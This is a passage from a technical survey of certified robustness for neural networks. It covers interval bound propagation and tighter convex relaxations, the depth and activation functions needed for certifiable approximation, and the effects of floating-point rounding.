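Each ReLU switches on at the right end of a flip's box, so it has no effect on that box or any earlier one. On the next box it outweighs all the earlier ReLUs combined. The output intervals around 2, 4, 6 and 8 are [−1, −1], [7, 15], [−105, −33] and [295, 879], which all have the right sign. The pattern continues for any number of flips, and for other radii a growth factor of 4/(1 − α) works in place of 8.

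According to the abstract, no network with one hidden layer "can be proven to classify robustly" such datasets. This is true under the definition that requires exact outputs, but not if the label depends only on the output's sign. The abstract of the journal version by Mirman and colleagues mentions only the impossibility result that holds at every depth.

Avoiding the limit this way requires large weights. For nine flips at α = 0.5, the network needs only eight ReLUs, but its largest weight is 8⁸, or about 17 million. If the outputs at the flips must have sizes between 1 and H, certification is impossible for k ≥ 4 + H/α by the direct count. The theorem is therefore best read as a limit on networks whose outputs stay on one scale.

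Training can succeed with one hidden layer if the radius is small. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) study a wide network with random initial weights, where only the hidden layer is trained. They prove that, with high probability, training on the interval bounds reaches zero certified error on the training set, provided no two training inputs can become parallel vectors under the allowed perturbations. However wide the network is, their guarantee covers only radii below a threshold that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n³ for n training points.

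### A second hidden layer removes the obstacle

With two hidden layers, one network certifies any number of flips at any fixed α < 1, with outputs of exactly 1 and −1 and moderate weights. Let s = 1/(1 − α). For each positive flip c, take the two-ReLU network that certified the three points, centre it on c and add an outer ReLU:

p(x) = R(1 − R(s(x − c − α)) − R(s(c − α − x))).

Each bump equals 1 on the box of radius α around its center c and falls to 0 at c − 1 and c + 1. The network adds the bumps for all the positive flips, doubles the sum and subtracts 1. It uses three ReLUs for each positive flip and none for the negative ones.

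For α = 0.5 we have s = 2, and the bump for c = 4 is R(1 − R(2x − 9) − R(7 − 2x)). The table shows its interval analysis on the boxes around 4 and 6.

| Step | Box [3.5, 4.5], positive | Box [5.5, 6.5], negative |
|---|---|---|
| R(2x − 9) | [0, 0] | [2, 4] |
| R(7 − 2x) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 minus both | [1, 1] | [−3, −1] |
| Outer ReLU | [1, 1] | [0, 0] |

By the same calculation, the bump for the next positive flip, 8, is 0 on both boxes, so the output intervals are [1, 1] and [−1, −1]. The second column shows why the extra layer helps. Beyond the bump, the inner ReLU stays active and its interval has width 2, but the outer ReLU replaces everything below 0 with 0. In a network with one hidden layer, that width would pass directly to the output.

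The analysis is exact on every box of radius α, including boxes that are not centred on a flip. Such a box has width 2α, so at most one of a bump's two inner ReLUs can vary on it. The box also touches at most one bump, since neighbouring bumps are 2 apart. For example, on [4, 5] the analysis gives [−1, 1], which is the true range.

With a simpler bump, the earlier network for a finite dataset also needs only two hidden layers. The data are first rescaled so that the closest points are 2 apart. The bump for a positive point adds up how far x lies outside the point's box in each coordinate, divides by 2 − 2α, subtracts the result from 1 and applies a ReLU. It is 0 on the box of every negative point, because the two boxes are at least 2 − 2α apart in some coordinate. Doubling the sum of the bumps and subtracting 1, as for the flips, makes the final clip unnecessary. Each bump uses 2m + 1 ReLUs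 for m inputs, instead of 10m − 3.

### The depth needed to approximate ranges

Mirman and colleagues say their result is in "stark contrast" to the classical theorem, in which one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function. The contrast is sharpest for δ-interval approximation, because the network's values must stay close to the target and cannot grow from one point to the next.

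ReLU networks with one hidden layer cannot interval-approximate even |x| on [−1, 1] to arbitrary precision. With a single input, each ReLU's term only rises or only falls, so the output interval is at least as wide as the network's total rise and fall. A δ-interval approximation of |x| must fall by at least 1 − 2δ and then rise by at least as much, but its output interval on [−1, 1] can be at most 1 + 2δ wide. Therefore 2 − 4δ ≤ 1 + 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/6.

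Two hidden layers can approximate |x| with arbitrarily small interval errors, but they cannot do this for some other functions. Consider a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1, 0, 1 and 0 at four points p < q < p′ < q′. Let g be the input to a ReLU in the second hidden layer. Since g is a sum of monotone terms, the upper bound that interval analysis computes for it on [p, p′] is at least g(p) + g(p′) − g(q). The same inequality holds for the ReLU's output u, with u in place of g.

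If u has a positive output weight, the inequality shows that u(p) − u(q) + u(p′) − u(q′) is at most the width of u's interval. If the weight is negative, the same argument on q, p′ and q′ shows that the negative of this expression is at most that width. Summing the weighted contributions of all the hidden neurons shows that n(p) − n(q) + n(p′) − n(q′) is at most the width of the output interval, which is at most 1 + 2δ. But this sum must be at least 2 − 4δ, so again δ ≥ 1/6.

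Three hidden layers are enough for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, with any number of inputs. The slices from the approximation theorem need bumps that are 1 on a grid box and 0 at a distance of 1/M outside it. The first two layers compute these bumps using the sum of overshoots, multiplied by M instead of divided by 2 − 2α. The third layer clips each slice.

Earlier constructions are deeper. Wang and colleagues' ReLU bump has depth 4 for any number of inputs, and the bump in the original proof has depth about 3 + log₂ m. Mirman and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with showing that two hidden layers are enough, but the argument above rules this out for ReLU networks.

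### What depth costs, and what is open with more inputs

Additional layers help only if their ReLUs cut off excess width; otherwise they usually add to it. For example, let a layer without ReLUs map (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2). Applying it twice returns the original point, but each application makes the computed intervals √2 times wider. Twenty such layers therefore compute the identity with interval bounds that are 1,024 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and shows that bounds can grow exponentially in linear models. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports the same growth with depth in a trained network with many narrow layers. Removing weights suppressed this growth.

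With several inputs, it is less clear what one hidden layer can certify when only the sign of the output matters. The network with rapidly growing weights still works if the data points can be ordered so that a hyperplane separates each point's box from the earlier ones. Many datasets have no such order. For example, if points with alternating labels lie close together on a large circle, every point's box overlaps the convex hull of the others, so no point can come last. Neither the theorem on flips nor this construction shows whether some other network with one hidden layer certifies such a dataset.

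The limit also depends on the type of neuron. appliedAI's *Boosting Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* describes shallow networks whose neurons measure the l-infinity distance from the input to a stored centre. If the data are suitably separated, such a network with one neuron per training point can reach 100% robust accuracy.

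## Other activation functions and floating-point arithmetic

The results so far concern ReLU networks that compute with exact real numbers. Many networks use other activation functions, and computers round the numbers they compute with. The approximation theorem still holds under both changes. The impossibility of exact bounds holds for every continuous activation that never decreases, but it fails for the absolute value and for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

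### Squashable activations

Wang and colleagues prove the approximation theorem for every activation function that they call squashable. A function σ is squashable if it never decreases and has finite limits a < b at the far left and far right, or if someone can build such a function from copies of σ, sums and constants. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and qualifies directly, as does tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. ReLU grows without limit. So do softplus, log(1 + e^x), and ELU, which equals x for positive x and e^x − 1 for negative x. For these three, the function

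q(x) = σ(1 − σ(−x))

has the required shape. As x grows, σ(−x) can only fall, so 1 − σ(−x) can only rise, and so can q. At the far left, σ(−x) grows without limit, its negative pulls the outer σ to the far left, and q approaches the left limit of σ, called l. At the far right, σ(−x) approaches l, so q approaches σ(1 − l).

| Activation σ | Left limit l | Limits of q |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 and 1 |
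| softplus | 0 | 0 and log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31 |
| ELU | −1 | −1 and 2 |

With ReLU, q is the mirror image of the network h2(x) = R(1 − R(x)), so q(x) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0.

### How a steep activation acts as a step

Shifting and scaling q gives it the limits 0 and 1. For any tolerance θ > 0 there is then a number D such that q(z) > 1 − θ for z ≥ D and q(z) < θ for z ≤ −D. If the grid on the input domain has spacing w, multiplying the input by μ = 2D/w, which Wang and colleagues call the dilation factor, compresses the rise into one grid step, so q(μx) < θ for x ≤ −w/2 and q(μx) > 1 − θ for x ≥ w/2.

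The difference of two such steps marks one side [a, b] of a grid box:

T(x) = q(μ(x − a + w/2)) − q(μ(x − b − w/2)).

For an interval I of inputs, interval analysis gives the following bounds.

- If I lies inside [a, b], the first term is above 1 − θ and the second below θ, so T#(I) lies in (1 − 2θ, 1].
- If I lies at least w outside [a, b], both terms are within θ of 0 or both are within θ of 1, so T#(I) lies in (−θ, θ).
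- The upper end of T#(I) is never above 1.

For a grid box G with m sides, the indicator network is

N(x) = q(μ(w/2 + the sum over all coordinates i of [Tᵢ(xᵢ) − 1 + 2θ])).

On a box inside G, every bracket is positive, so the argument of q exceeds μw/2 = D and the output is above 1 − θ. If a box misses G by at least w in some coordinate, that coordinate's bracket is below 3θ − 1 and each of the others is at most 2θ, so the sum is below (2m + 1)θ − 1. If θ ≤ 1/(4m + 2), the sum is therefore below −1/2. With w < 1/2, the sum plus w/2 is then below −w/2, so the output is below θ.

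The rest follows the slicing construction for ReLU networks. Each slice adds the indicators of its grid boxes, subtracts 1/2 and applies a steep q again, which gives three hidden layers for the sigmoid. The only difference is that a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so indicators that should be 0 can each leak up to θ, and there may be very many of them. Wang and colleagues therefore require θ to be at most 1/4 divided by the number of grid boxes, and at most 1 divided by the number of slices. The second condition keeps the total leakage of all the slices below the height of one slice. With this leakage, each end of the output interval can be off by three slices rather than the two in the ReLU construction, so the slices have height δ/3 instead of δ/2.

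The μ needed to control leakage depends on how fast the activation approaches its limits. For a function of two inputs with Lipschitz constant 1 and a range of length 1, δ = 0.1 gives 30 slices, a grid spacing of about 1/30 and about 246,000 grid boxes, and θ must be about one millionth. The sigmoid is within θ of its limits at D = 13.8, so μ is about 830. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is also squashable, but it approaches its limits so slowly that μ is about 30 million. The function q for ReLU reaches 0 and 1 exactly, so μ = 60 is enough.

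### A polynomial activation that also works

Wang and colleagues add that the theorem cannot hold for polynomial activations, because the classical theorem of Leshno and colleagues excludes them. That theorem is about one hidden layer, however, and with more layers the conclusion fails. Consider the activation x² on inputs in [0, 1], and let

g(x) = (1 − (1 − x)²)².

The interval bounds for g are exact because x appears only once and both squarings act on numbers between 0 and 1, where squaring is increasing. The function g fixes 0, 1 and a point near 0.38. It lowers every number between 0 and that point and raises every number between that point and 1. Six applications send [0, 0.3] into [0, 0.001] and [0.5, 1] into [0.999, 1]. More applications give a step as sharp as desired, which can replace q(μx) throughout the construction because all the arguments are bounded and can be scaled into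 [0, 1]. With real arithmetic, the only polynomials excluded are those of degree 0 or 1, because networks built from them compute only affine functions.

### Does the impossibility depend on the activation?

Mirman and colleagues state that their impossibility theorems extend "trivially to any monotone bounded activation". For the three-point theorem, the condition should be monotone and continuous instead of monotone and bounded. The proof uses two facts about the ReLU. If it gives the same output at two inputs, it gives that output everywhere between them. If it rises from one value to another over an interval, it takes all the values in between strictly inside that interval. Every continuous function that never decreases has both properties, including unbounded ones such as the ReLU. So no single network of sigmoids certifies the points −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1, although for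 each such radius some network does.

A step function shows why continuity matters. Let s(z) be 1 for z > 0 and 0 otherwise, which is monotone and bounded, and take

n(x) = s(x + 1) + s(1 − x) − 3/2.

Both steps are exactly 1 on [−r, r] with r < 1, so the output interval is [1/2, 1/2]. One step is 1 and the other is 0 on the boxes of radius r around −2 and 2, so the output interval there is [−1/2, −1/2]. Interval analysis therefore certifies the points −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1.

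The absolute value does the same without any jump. Interval analysis with |x| as an activation uses its true range on each interval, for example [0, r] on [−r, r]. The network 1 − |x| then has these bounds for r < 1:

- On [−r, r], the interval is [1 − r, 1], which is positive.
- On [2 − r, 2 + r], it is [−1 − r, −1 + r], which is negative, and the box around −2 gives the same interval.

With the absolute value as activation, the impossibility proof fails at the activation step, because |x| equals 1 at −1 and at 1 but nowhere between them. Composing absolute values makes it possible to certify more points. The network |||x| − 4| − 2| − 1 has three activations, and its interval bounds are exact on every input interval. It certifies nine points with alternating labels, from −8 to 8 in steps of 2, at every radius below 1.

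Since |x| = R(x) + R(−x), the networks 1 − |x| and 1 − R(x) − R(−x) compute the same function, but interval analysis certifies the second at 0 only up to radius 1/2. The first differs only in that one rule bounds both ReLUs together. Any function could be used as an activation with its own exact rule, so an impossibility theorem has to restrict the elementary operations.

Mirman and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which activations such as the absolute value made neither training nor certification easier. They infer that more general impossibility theorems exist. They give no numbers, but the result also fits another explanation, that the three-point obstacle is not what holds back certified ReLU networks. If it were, removing it should have helped.

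### What rounding does to the constructions

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction of F bits and an exponent of E bits. The common 32-bit format has F = 23 and E = 8. There are only finitely many such numbers, so a computer rounds the result of each addition or multiplication to the nearest one. We write these rounded operations as ⊕ and ⊗.

Hwang and colleagues point out that rounding breaks the earlier proofs. For example, when x > y > 0, the network Min computes the smaller number as ½[(x + y) − (x − y)]. With x = 1 and y = 2^(−30) in the 32-bit format, x + y and x − y both round to 1, so the network outputs 0 instead of 2^(−30). Steep activations can also require weights or intermediate values larger than the largest floating-point number.

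Their theorem is nevertheless stronger than the one for real numbers. Let f be any function of d real variables, continuous or not, and let f̂ be f with its values rounded to floating-point numbers. For a broad class of activations there is a floating-point network n such that, for every box B of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1,

n#(B) = [min of f̂ on B, max of f̂ on B].

Interval analysis therefore gives the exact range of the rounded target, with δ = 0. The rules for n# round to the nearest number, as the network does, because the bounds have to contain what the program computes. Standard interval software instead rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so that the result contains the exact real value.

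The theorem assumes E ≥ 5 and 3 ≤ F ≤ 2^(E−1), which covers the 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit formats in common use. For ReLU it also holds in two 8-bit formats. The activation σ has to meet three conditions:

- σ outputs exactly 0 at some input and a value of moderate size (at most about 5/4) at another, and stays between these two values for all inputs in between.
- There is a threshold η such that σ separates the numbers up to η from the numbers above it. All outputs on one side are at most σ(η), and all outputs on the other are at least the larger value that σ takes at the next number after η, or the same with the order reversed.
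- σ does not grow too fast away from η, which prevents overflow.

Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, ELU, softplus, sigmoid and tanh satisfy these conditions, as do those of GELU and Mish, which are smooth but not monotone. An activation that is constant over the floating-point range and rises only beyond it does not satisfy them, although it is squashable over the reals.

### Rounding as a source of steps

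Even the identity, σ(x) = x, satisfies the conditions. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can only compute a linear function plus a constant, but rounding makes it non-linear. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 5/8 in exact arithmetic gives results that approach 0. In floating-point arithmetic, a positive number shrinks until it reaches ω, the smallest positive floating-point number, and stays there because 5/8 of ω rounds back to ω. A negative number ends at −ω, and 0 stays 0. Adding ω and multiplying by 5/8 once more gives 0 for every negative input and ω for every other input. In the 32-bit format, ω = 2^(−149), so multiplying by 2^127 and then by 2^22 turns ω into 1.

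This gives an exact step function that uses a little over 200 multiplications and one addition. Its interval bounds are exact because every operation is monotone and x appears only once. Hwang and colleagues prove more generally that floating-point additions and multiplications alone can reproduce any terminating program that takes finite floating-point numbers and returns finite or infinite ones, together with its exact interval bounds.

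For other activations, they use the same effect around the threshold η. Each round of scaling, shifting and applying σ at least halves the distance from η or from the next number above it, and rounding closes the remaining gap. The construction then builds the network in stages:

1. For every floating-point number z, it builds exact steps for "x ≥ z" and "x ≤ z".
2. It adds the steps for all the sides of a box and applies another step, which gives 1 on the box and 0 elsewhere. With many inputs it has to add in groups. In the 16-bit format, a running sum of ones stops at 2,048, since adding another 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.
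3. For any set of inputs, it adds the indicators of all the boxes inside the set and applies a step.
4. It slices the range of f̂ at every floating-point value z, using the set where f̂ ≥ z, and adds the slices with weights chosen so that each partial sum rounds to exactly the right value.

Every slice now has an exact interval on every box. The errors of the ReLU construction came from slices near the ends of the range, because over the reals a bump takes some distance to fall from 1 to 0, while the exact steps do not.

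The network is even less practical than the one for real numbers. The 16-bit format has 30,721 numbers from −1 to 1, which form about 472 million intervals for a single input.

### Where the impossibility proof stops working

The proof for the three points relies on the network being continuous, so it must output 0 where the boxes meet. A floating-point network can be positive at one floating-point number and negative at the next, so it need not output 0 anywhere.

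If it does output 0 at both meeting points, the proof then relies on the inversion lemma, which fails even for multiplication by 2. The inputs ω and 2ω give the outputs 2ω and 4ω, but no floating-point input gives 3ω, because 1.5ω is not a floating-point number.

Floating-point arithmetic also allows only finitely many radii, and this alone makes it possible to certify the three points. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24). In exact arithmetic, the two-ReLU network with slope s certifies the point 0 at every radius below 1 − 1/(2s). With s = 2^24, it certifies all three points at every radius below 1 that the 32-bit format can represent.

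Hwang and colleagues also deduce that every floating-point classifier that is robust on a set of inputs has a counterpart that makes the same predictions on that set and can be certified by interval analysis. They construct the counterpart with a target output of 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the others. Interval analysis is bad at comparing outputs that vary together, and this target removes the need to do so.

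### Summation order and quantised networks

The theorem of Hwang and colleagues assumes that the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds activations correctly. Graphics processors often add in other orders, which can change the result. In the 32-bit format, for example, (1 ⊕ 2^(−30)) ⊕ (−1) is 0, but (1 ⊕ (−1)) ⊕ 2^(−30) is 2^(−30). Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) remove both assumptions in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders and Inexact Activation Implementations*. They prove that networks with ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, sine and several other activations can represent every function between floating-point numbers, for any fixed order of addition and with small errors in the activation. The first layer must be able to distinguish any two inputs, and correctly rounded cosine fails this condition in several formats. Their result concerns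 outputs at individual inputs, so it does not extend the exact interval bounds to arbitrary orders.

Quantised networks store their weights with few bits. Some work on them keeps the arithmetic exact, while other work also fixes the number of bits in the arithmetic, which can change what a network can represent, as *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Interval approximation is still possible when only the weights are coarse. The ReLU construction works if the grid spacing, the slopes and the slice heights are all powers of 2. Weights of 0, ±½ and ±1 can then produce every factor by repeated doubling or halving, and doubling a non-negative value by adding two copies of it keeps the interval bounds exact. The network needs more neurons and layers to make up for the lower precision.

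Verification is also hard in finite precision. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, for quantised networks of fixed precision, deciding whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output satisfying others remains NP-complete. A fast procedure for converting every such network into one with exact interval bounds would therefore face the same obstacle as over the real numbers.

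## Do tighter relaxations remove the limit?

Interval analysis stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Tighter convex relaxations keep some of this dependence but require more computation. They make exact bounds possible for functions of one input. With two inputs, no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time gives exact bounds for any network that computes a function as simple as max(x, y).

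### Three tighter relaxations

DeepPoly, the triangle relaxation and multi-neuron relaxations all handle weights and biases exactly, so x − x gives 0 instead of [−1, 1]. They also handle a ReLU exactly if its input interval [l, u] does not cross zero, because the ReLU is then linear on the box. They differ only on unstable ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u.

DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, bounds every neuron from below and above by linear functions of the network's inputs. For an unstable ReLU with input v in [l, u], the upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of its graph, u(v − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is either 0 or v, and implementations usually choose between them for each neuron. In their study of convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues analyse DeepPoly-0, which always uses 0, and DeepPoly-1, which always uses v.

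The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u], so no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. However, the number of linear bounds on a single neuron, written in terms of the network's inputs, can grow exponentially with depth.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons of a layer together, using the convex hull of their joint inputs and outputs. *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the gain with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0. For x in [−1, 1], interval analysis gives [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives [−½, ½], because at x = 0 it allows each ReLU any value from 0 to ½, independently of the other. Relaxing both ReLUs together gives exactly 0.

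### Exact bounds with one input

Linear bounds are enough to certify the three points at −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1. DeepPoly does this for the network 1 − R(x) − R(−x), which has two ReLUs and weights of size 1, while interval analysis certifies the same network at 0 only up to radius ½. On [−r, r], DeepPoly's upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. These add up to r, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − r, which is the true minimum. Around the outer points, no ReLU is unstable for r < 1, so DeepPoly certifies those points too.

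Baader and colleagues ask whether every function in a given class of CPWL functions has a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. In their table, "no" means that at least one function in the class has no such network.

| Inputs | Relaxation | All CPWL | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | no | yes | no | yes |
| One | DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 | open | yes | yes | yes |
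| One | Triangle | open | yes | yes | yes |
| One | Multi-neuron, whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no | no |

The entries for monotone functions of one input come from the two-ReLU steps described earlier. A convex CPWL function of one input is a linear function plus ReLUs with positive weights. The triangle relaxation gives the exact convex hull of each ReLU's graph, and for these functions the sum of the hulls is the hull of the sum, so the bounds are exact. A network with one hidden layer is enough for multi-neuron relaxations. It can compute every CPWL function of one input, and its output is linear in the hidden values, so the convex hull of the whole layer's graph gives the exact range.

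DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation have the same table entries, but the triangle is exact for far more networks. In a network for a convex function, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its kink, if we adjust the linear part to match. A function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks and therefore 2^(n−1) such networks. The triangle is exact for all of them. If the function has a flat piece, DeepPoly-0 is exact for only one, in which every ReLU is inactive on that piece.

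Let F be the function that falls from 3 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, stays there until x = ½, and rises to 3 at x = 1. Two of its networks are

A(x) = 1 + 2R(−x) + 4R(x − ½)

B(x) = 1 − 2x + 2R(x) + 4R(x − ½)

In A, both ReLUs are zero on the flat piece, and DeepPoly-0 gives the exact range [1, 3] on [−1, 1]. For the lower bound of B, DeepPoly-0 replaces both ReLUs with 0, which leaves 1 − 2x, so it gives the range [−1, 3]. The triangle relaxation gives [1, 3] for both.

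### The two open entries

DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can be exact for functions of one input that are neither monotone nor convex. The table leaves this case open, but constructions from earlier sections are enough to prove it.

Any CPWL function f on a closed interval can be divided into slices by cutting its range at every value f takes at a kink or at an end of the domain. Between neighbouring cuts f has no kinks, so each slice consists of straight rises from 0 to its full height, straight falls from that height to 0, and flat stretches at the top or bottom.

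Let m(x) be the function that increases by 1 over each rise or fall and stays constant on the flat stretches. It never decreases, so the two-ReLU steps compute it with exact bounds. The slice is a regular zigzag applied to m(x), and nested absolute values compute that zigzag. For example, 1 − ||z − 2| − 1| goes from 0 to 1 and back twice as z runs from 0 to 4. Longer zigzags have |z − 4|, |z − 8| and so on as the innermost absolute value.

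Each absolute value |v| equals R(v) + R(−v). If the bounds on v are exact, the triangle relaxation gives the exact range of |v|, and so does DeepPoly-0. For DeepPoly-1, we replace every R(v) with v + R(−v), which Baader and colleagues show makes its bounds identical to those of DeepPoly-0. The bounds on every slice are therefore exact. On any box, all the slices reach their minimum and maximum where f does, so the bounds on their sum are exact too.

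Interval analysis fails at only one step of this construction, the absolute value, because it bounds R(v) and R(−v) separately.

### Why max(x, y) defeats the triangle relaxation

A single ReLU is enough to compute the function max(x, y) = y + R(x − y). The function is convex, and because it never decreases in either input, its values at the lowest and highest corners of a box give its exact range there. Baader and colleagues nevertheless prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. No other single-neuron relaxation is tighter, so none can be exact on every box either.

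The proof first restricts the network to a small square centered on a point of the diagonal x = y. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so we can choose a square in which every ReLU is always active, always inactive, or switches exactly on the diagonal. Shifting and scaling both inputs equally does the same to their maximum, so we can take the square to be [−1, 1]².

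The next step reduces the network to one layer. Let z = x − y. Inside the square, every ReLU that switches does so at z = 0. A weighted sum of such ReLUs equals γz + αR(z) for some constants γ and α, and the triangle relaxation bounds this shorter expression at least as tightly as the original sum. Applying a ReLU to an expression of this form gives another one of the same form, again without loosening the bounds. Working through the layers, we can replace the whole network with

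b + w₁x + w₂y + αR(x − y).

This equals max(x, y) only if b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1, which gives y + R(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The original network's bounds are at least as loose, so they are not exact on this square.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on R(x − y) | Bounds on y + R(x − y) |
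|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | [0, 2] |
| DeepPoly, triangle | (x − y + 1)/2 | [0, 3/2] |
| Multi-neuron | 1 − y | [0, 1] |

The triangle bound is loose by half the side of the square. The square may be tiny in the original coordinates, so the theorem doesn't rule out networks with arbitrarily small error. Such networks exist because the approximation theorem for intervals also holds for every tighter relaxation. The triangle relaxation with two or more inputs therefore has the same kind of limit as intervals with one input, where zero error is impossible for some simple functions but any positive error is achievable. If the impossibility of exact bounds explained why interval-certified image classifiers have low accuracy, we would expect an accuracy gap for the triangle relaxation as well.

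The multi-neuron bound is exact because R(x − y) never exceeds 1 − y on the unit square, and the two copies of y cancel. The relaxation must include y along with the ReLU to find this inequality. The first multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, groups only unstable ReLUs, and this network has just one, so it gives an upper bound of 3/2, like the triangle relaxation. The relaxation that includes y extends to any number of inputs by nesting, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃). The inner maximum does not depend on x₃, so the same argument applies at each stage.

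### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Researchers had attributed the failures of convex relaxations to treating neurons one at a time, and named the limit the single-neuron convex barrier. Mao and colleagues show that a barrier remains when a relaxation treats whole layers together, and call it the universal convex barrier. Their revised paper appeared in 2026 as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and they have formalised its proofs in Lean.

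The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation starts from the convex set it has computed for one layer and takes the exact convex hull of the graph of the next. The counterexample in the proof has one input and two neurons in its first hidden layer. With its scale factor set to 1, it is

C(x) = 2|R(x + 1) − 1| + 2|R(x) − ½|,

where two ReLUs in the second hidden layer compute each absolute value. On [−1, 1], this is the function F again, with the range [1, 3].

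The values of the two ReLUs in the first hidden layer form a point in the plane. As x increases from −1 to 0 and then to 1, this point moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1). Any convex set containing this path also contains the midpoint of its ends, (1, ½), but no input produces this point. At (1, ½), both absolute values are 0, and so is the output. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by T raises the error to at least T, so the error has no upper limit.

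A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers at once. Mao and colleagues make such a relaxation fail by separating the bent path from the rest of the network with layers that only copy their inputs. C has five layers if each linear step and each row of ReLUs counts as one. Adding 55 copying layers brings the total to 60, and even a relaxation that computes the exact convex hull of any 54 consecutive layers then gives a lower bound of at most 0. No block of 54 consecutive layers includes layers from both parts, so the relaxation has to replace the path with its convex hull.

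The same method works for any fixed fraction of the depth below 1. Relaxing all the layers at once is exact, but finding the convex hull of the whole network's graph is at least as hard as verification itself. The theorem also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. For ReLU networks, the computed interval can also be arbitrarily many times wider than the true one.

Complete verifiers get around the barrier by dividing the problem. Branch and bound, the most effective method, picks an unstable ReLU, treats negative and positive inputs separately, and repeats this until the bounds are exact. Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases. In the nested network for the maximum of d numbers, a verifier that stops only when no unstable ReLU is left must handle 2^(d−1) cases, or 512 for ten numbers. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no division, but its convex hulls take a lot of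 computation for large networks, so fewer cases do not guarantee a faster verifier.

### Exact for this network, or for some network

The universal barrier is that for every relaxation short of the whole network, some network has bad bounds. The theorem on max(x, y) covers every network that computes that function. This difference matters because networks that compute the same function can have different bounds. For example, A and C both compute F on [−1, 1], but A has exact DeepPoly bounds there, while C has inexact bounds even under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation.

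Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network f and every convex polytope X of inputs, there is a network g that equals f on X and for which their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on X. The same holds for every CPWL function, since some ReLU network computes it. They contrast this with single-neuron relaxations, which cannot be exact for max(x, y).

The comparison mixes two requirements. In the rewriting theorem, the network g may depend on X, while the theorem on max(x, y) is about a single network with exact bounds on every box. For one box, even interval bounds become exact if two extra ReLUs clip the output to its true range on that box, as shown earlier. Clipping y + R(x − y) to [0, 1] gives exact interval bounds on the unit square, but on [0, ½]² the interval is still [0, 1], twice as wide as the true range.

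The proof of the rewriting theorem in an early version of the paper copied the inputs into every hidden layer, which does not work for C. With a copy of x as a third neuron in the first hidden layer, the midpoint becomes (1, ½, 0), and the output there is still 0. The current proof clips the output at its extremes on X, so the theorem is correct but does not separate multi-neuron relaxations from intervals.

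The difference appears when the same network must be used for every box. The network y + R(x − y) then has exact multi-neuron bounds, while no network for max(x, y) has exact single-neuron bounds. More generally, a relaxation of a whole layer is exact on every box for any network with one hidden layer. Such networks cannot compute some CPWL functions of two inputs, such as max(0, x, y), although the nested network for this function is still exact. Neither study determines whether every CPWL function of several inputs has a single network with exact multi-neuron bounds on every box.

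### Limits that belong to intervals

DeepPoly also removes the limit that Mirman and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer on alternating labels at 2, 4, 6 and so on. In the zigzag network, interval analysis adds up the absolute slopes of all the ReLUs that switched on earlier. But on a box of radius α < 1 around a flip, only the ReLU that bends at that flip is unstable. The others are linear there, so DeepPoly adds their slopes with the correct signs. It gives a lower bound of 1 − α around a positive flip, which is the true minimum, and an upper bound of −1 + α around a negative flip. DeepPoly therefore certifies any number of flips at every radius below 1, using one hidden layer with weights of size at most 2.

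Finding certifiable networks is computationally hard with DeepPoly as well as with intervals, because Wang and colleagues' hardness argument assumes only that the bounds can be computed in polynomial time.

The exponential lower bound on the size of certifiable networks depends more closely on the interval rules, because its proof uses the fact that these rules amount to non-decreasing steps. Relaxations that let terms cancel do not have this property, so the proof gives no lower bound on the size of the networks they can certify.

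## Whether the theorems cap accuracy on real data

Certified accuracy depends on only one box per test image, and all the boxes have the same radius ε. The approximation theorem determines what interval analysis can achieve at that radius on a given set of images, based on whether boxes around images with different labels overlap.

### From disjoint boxes to a certified classifier

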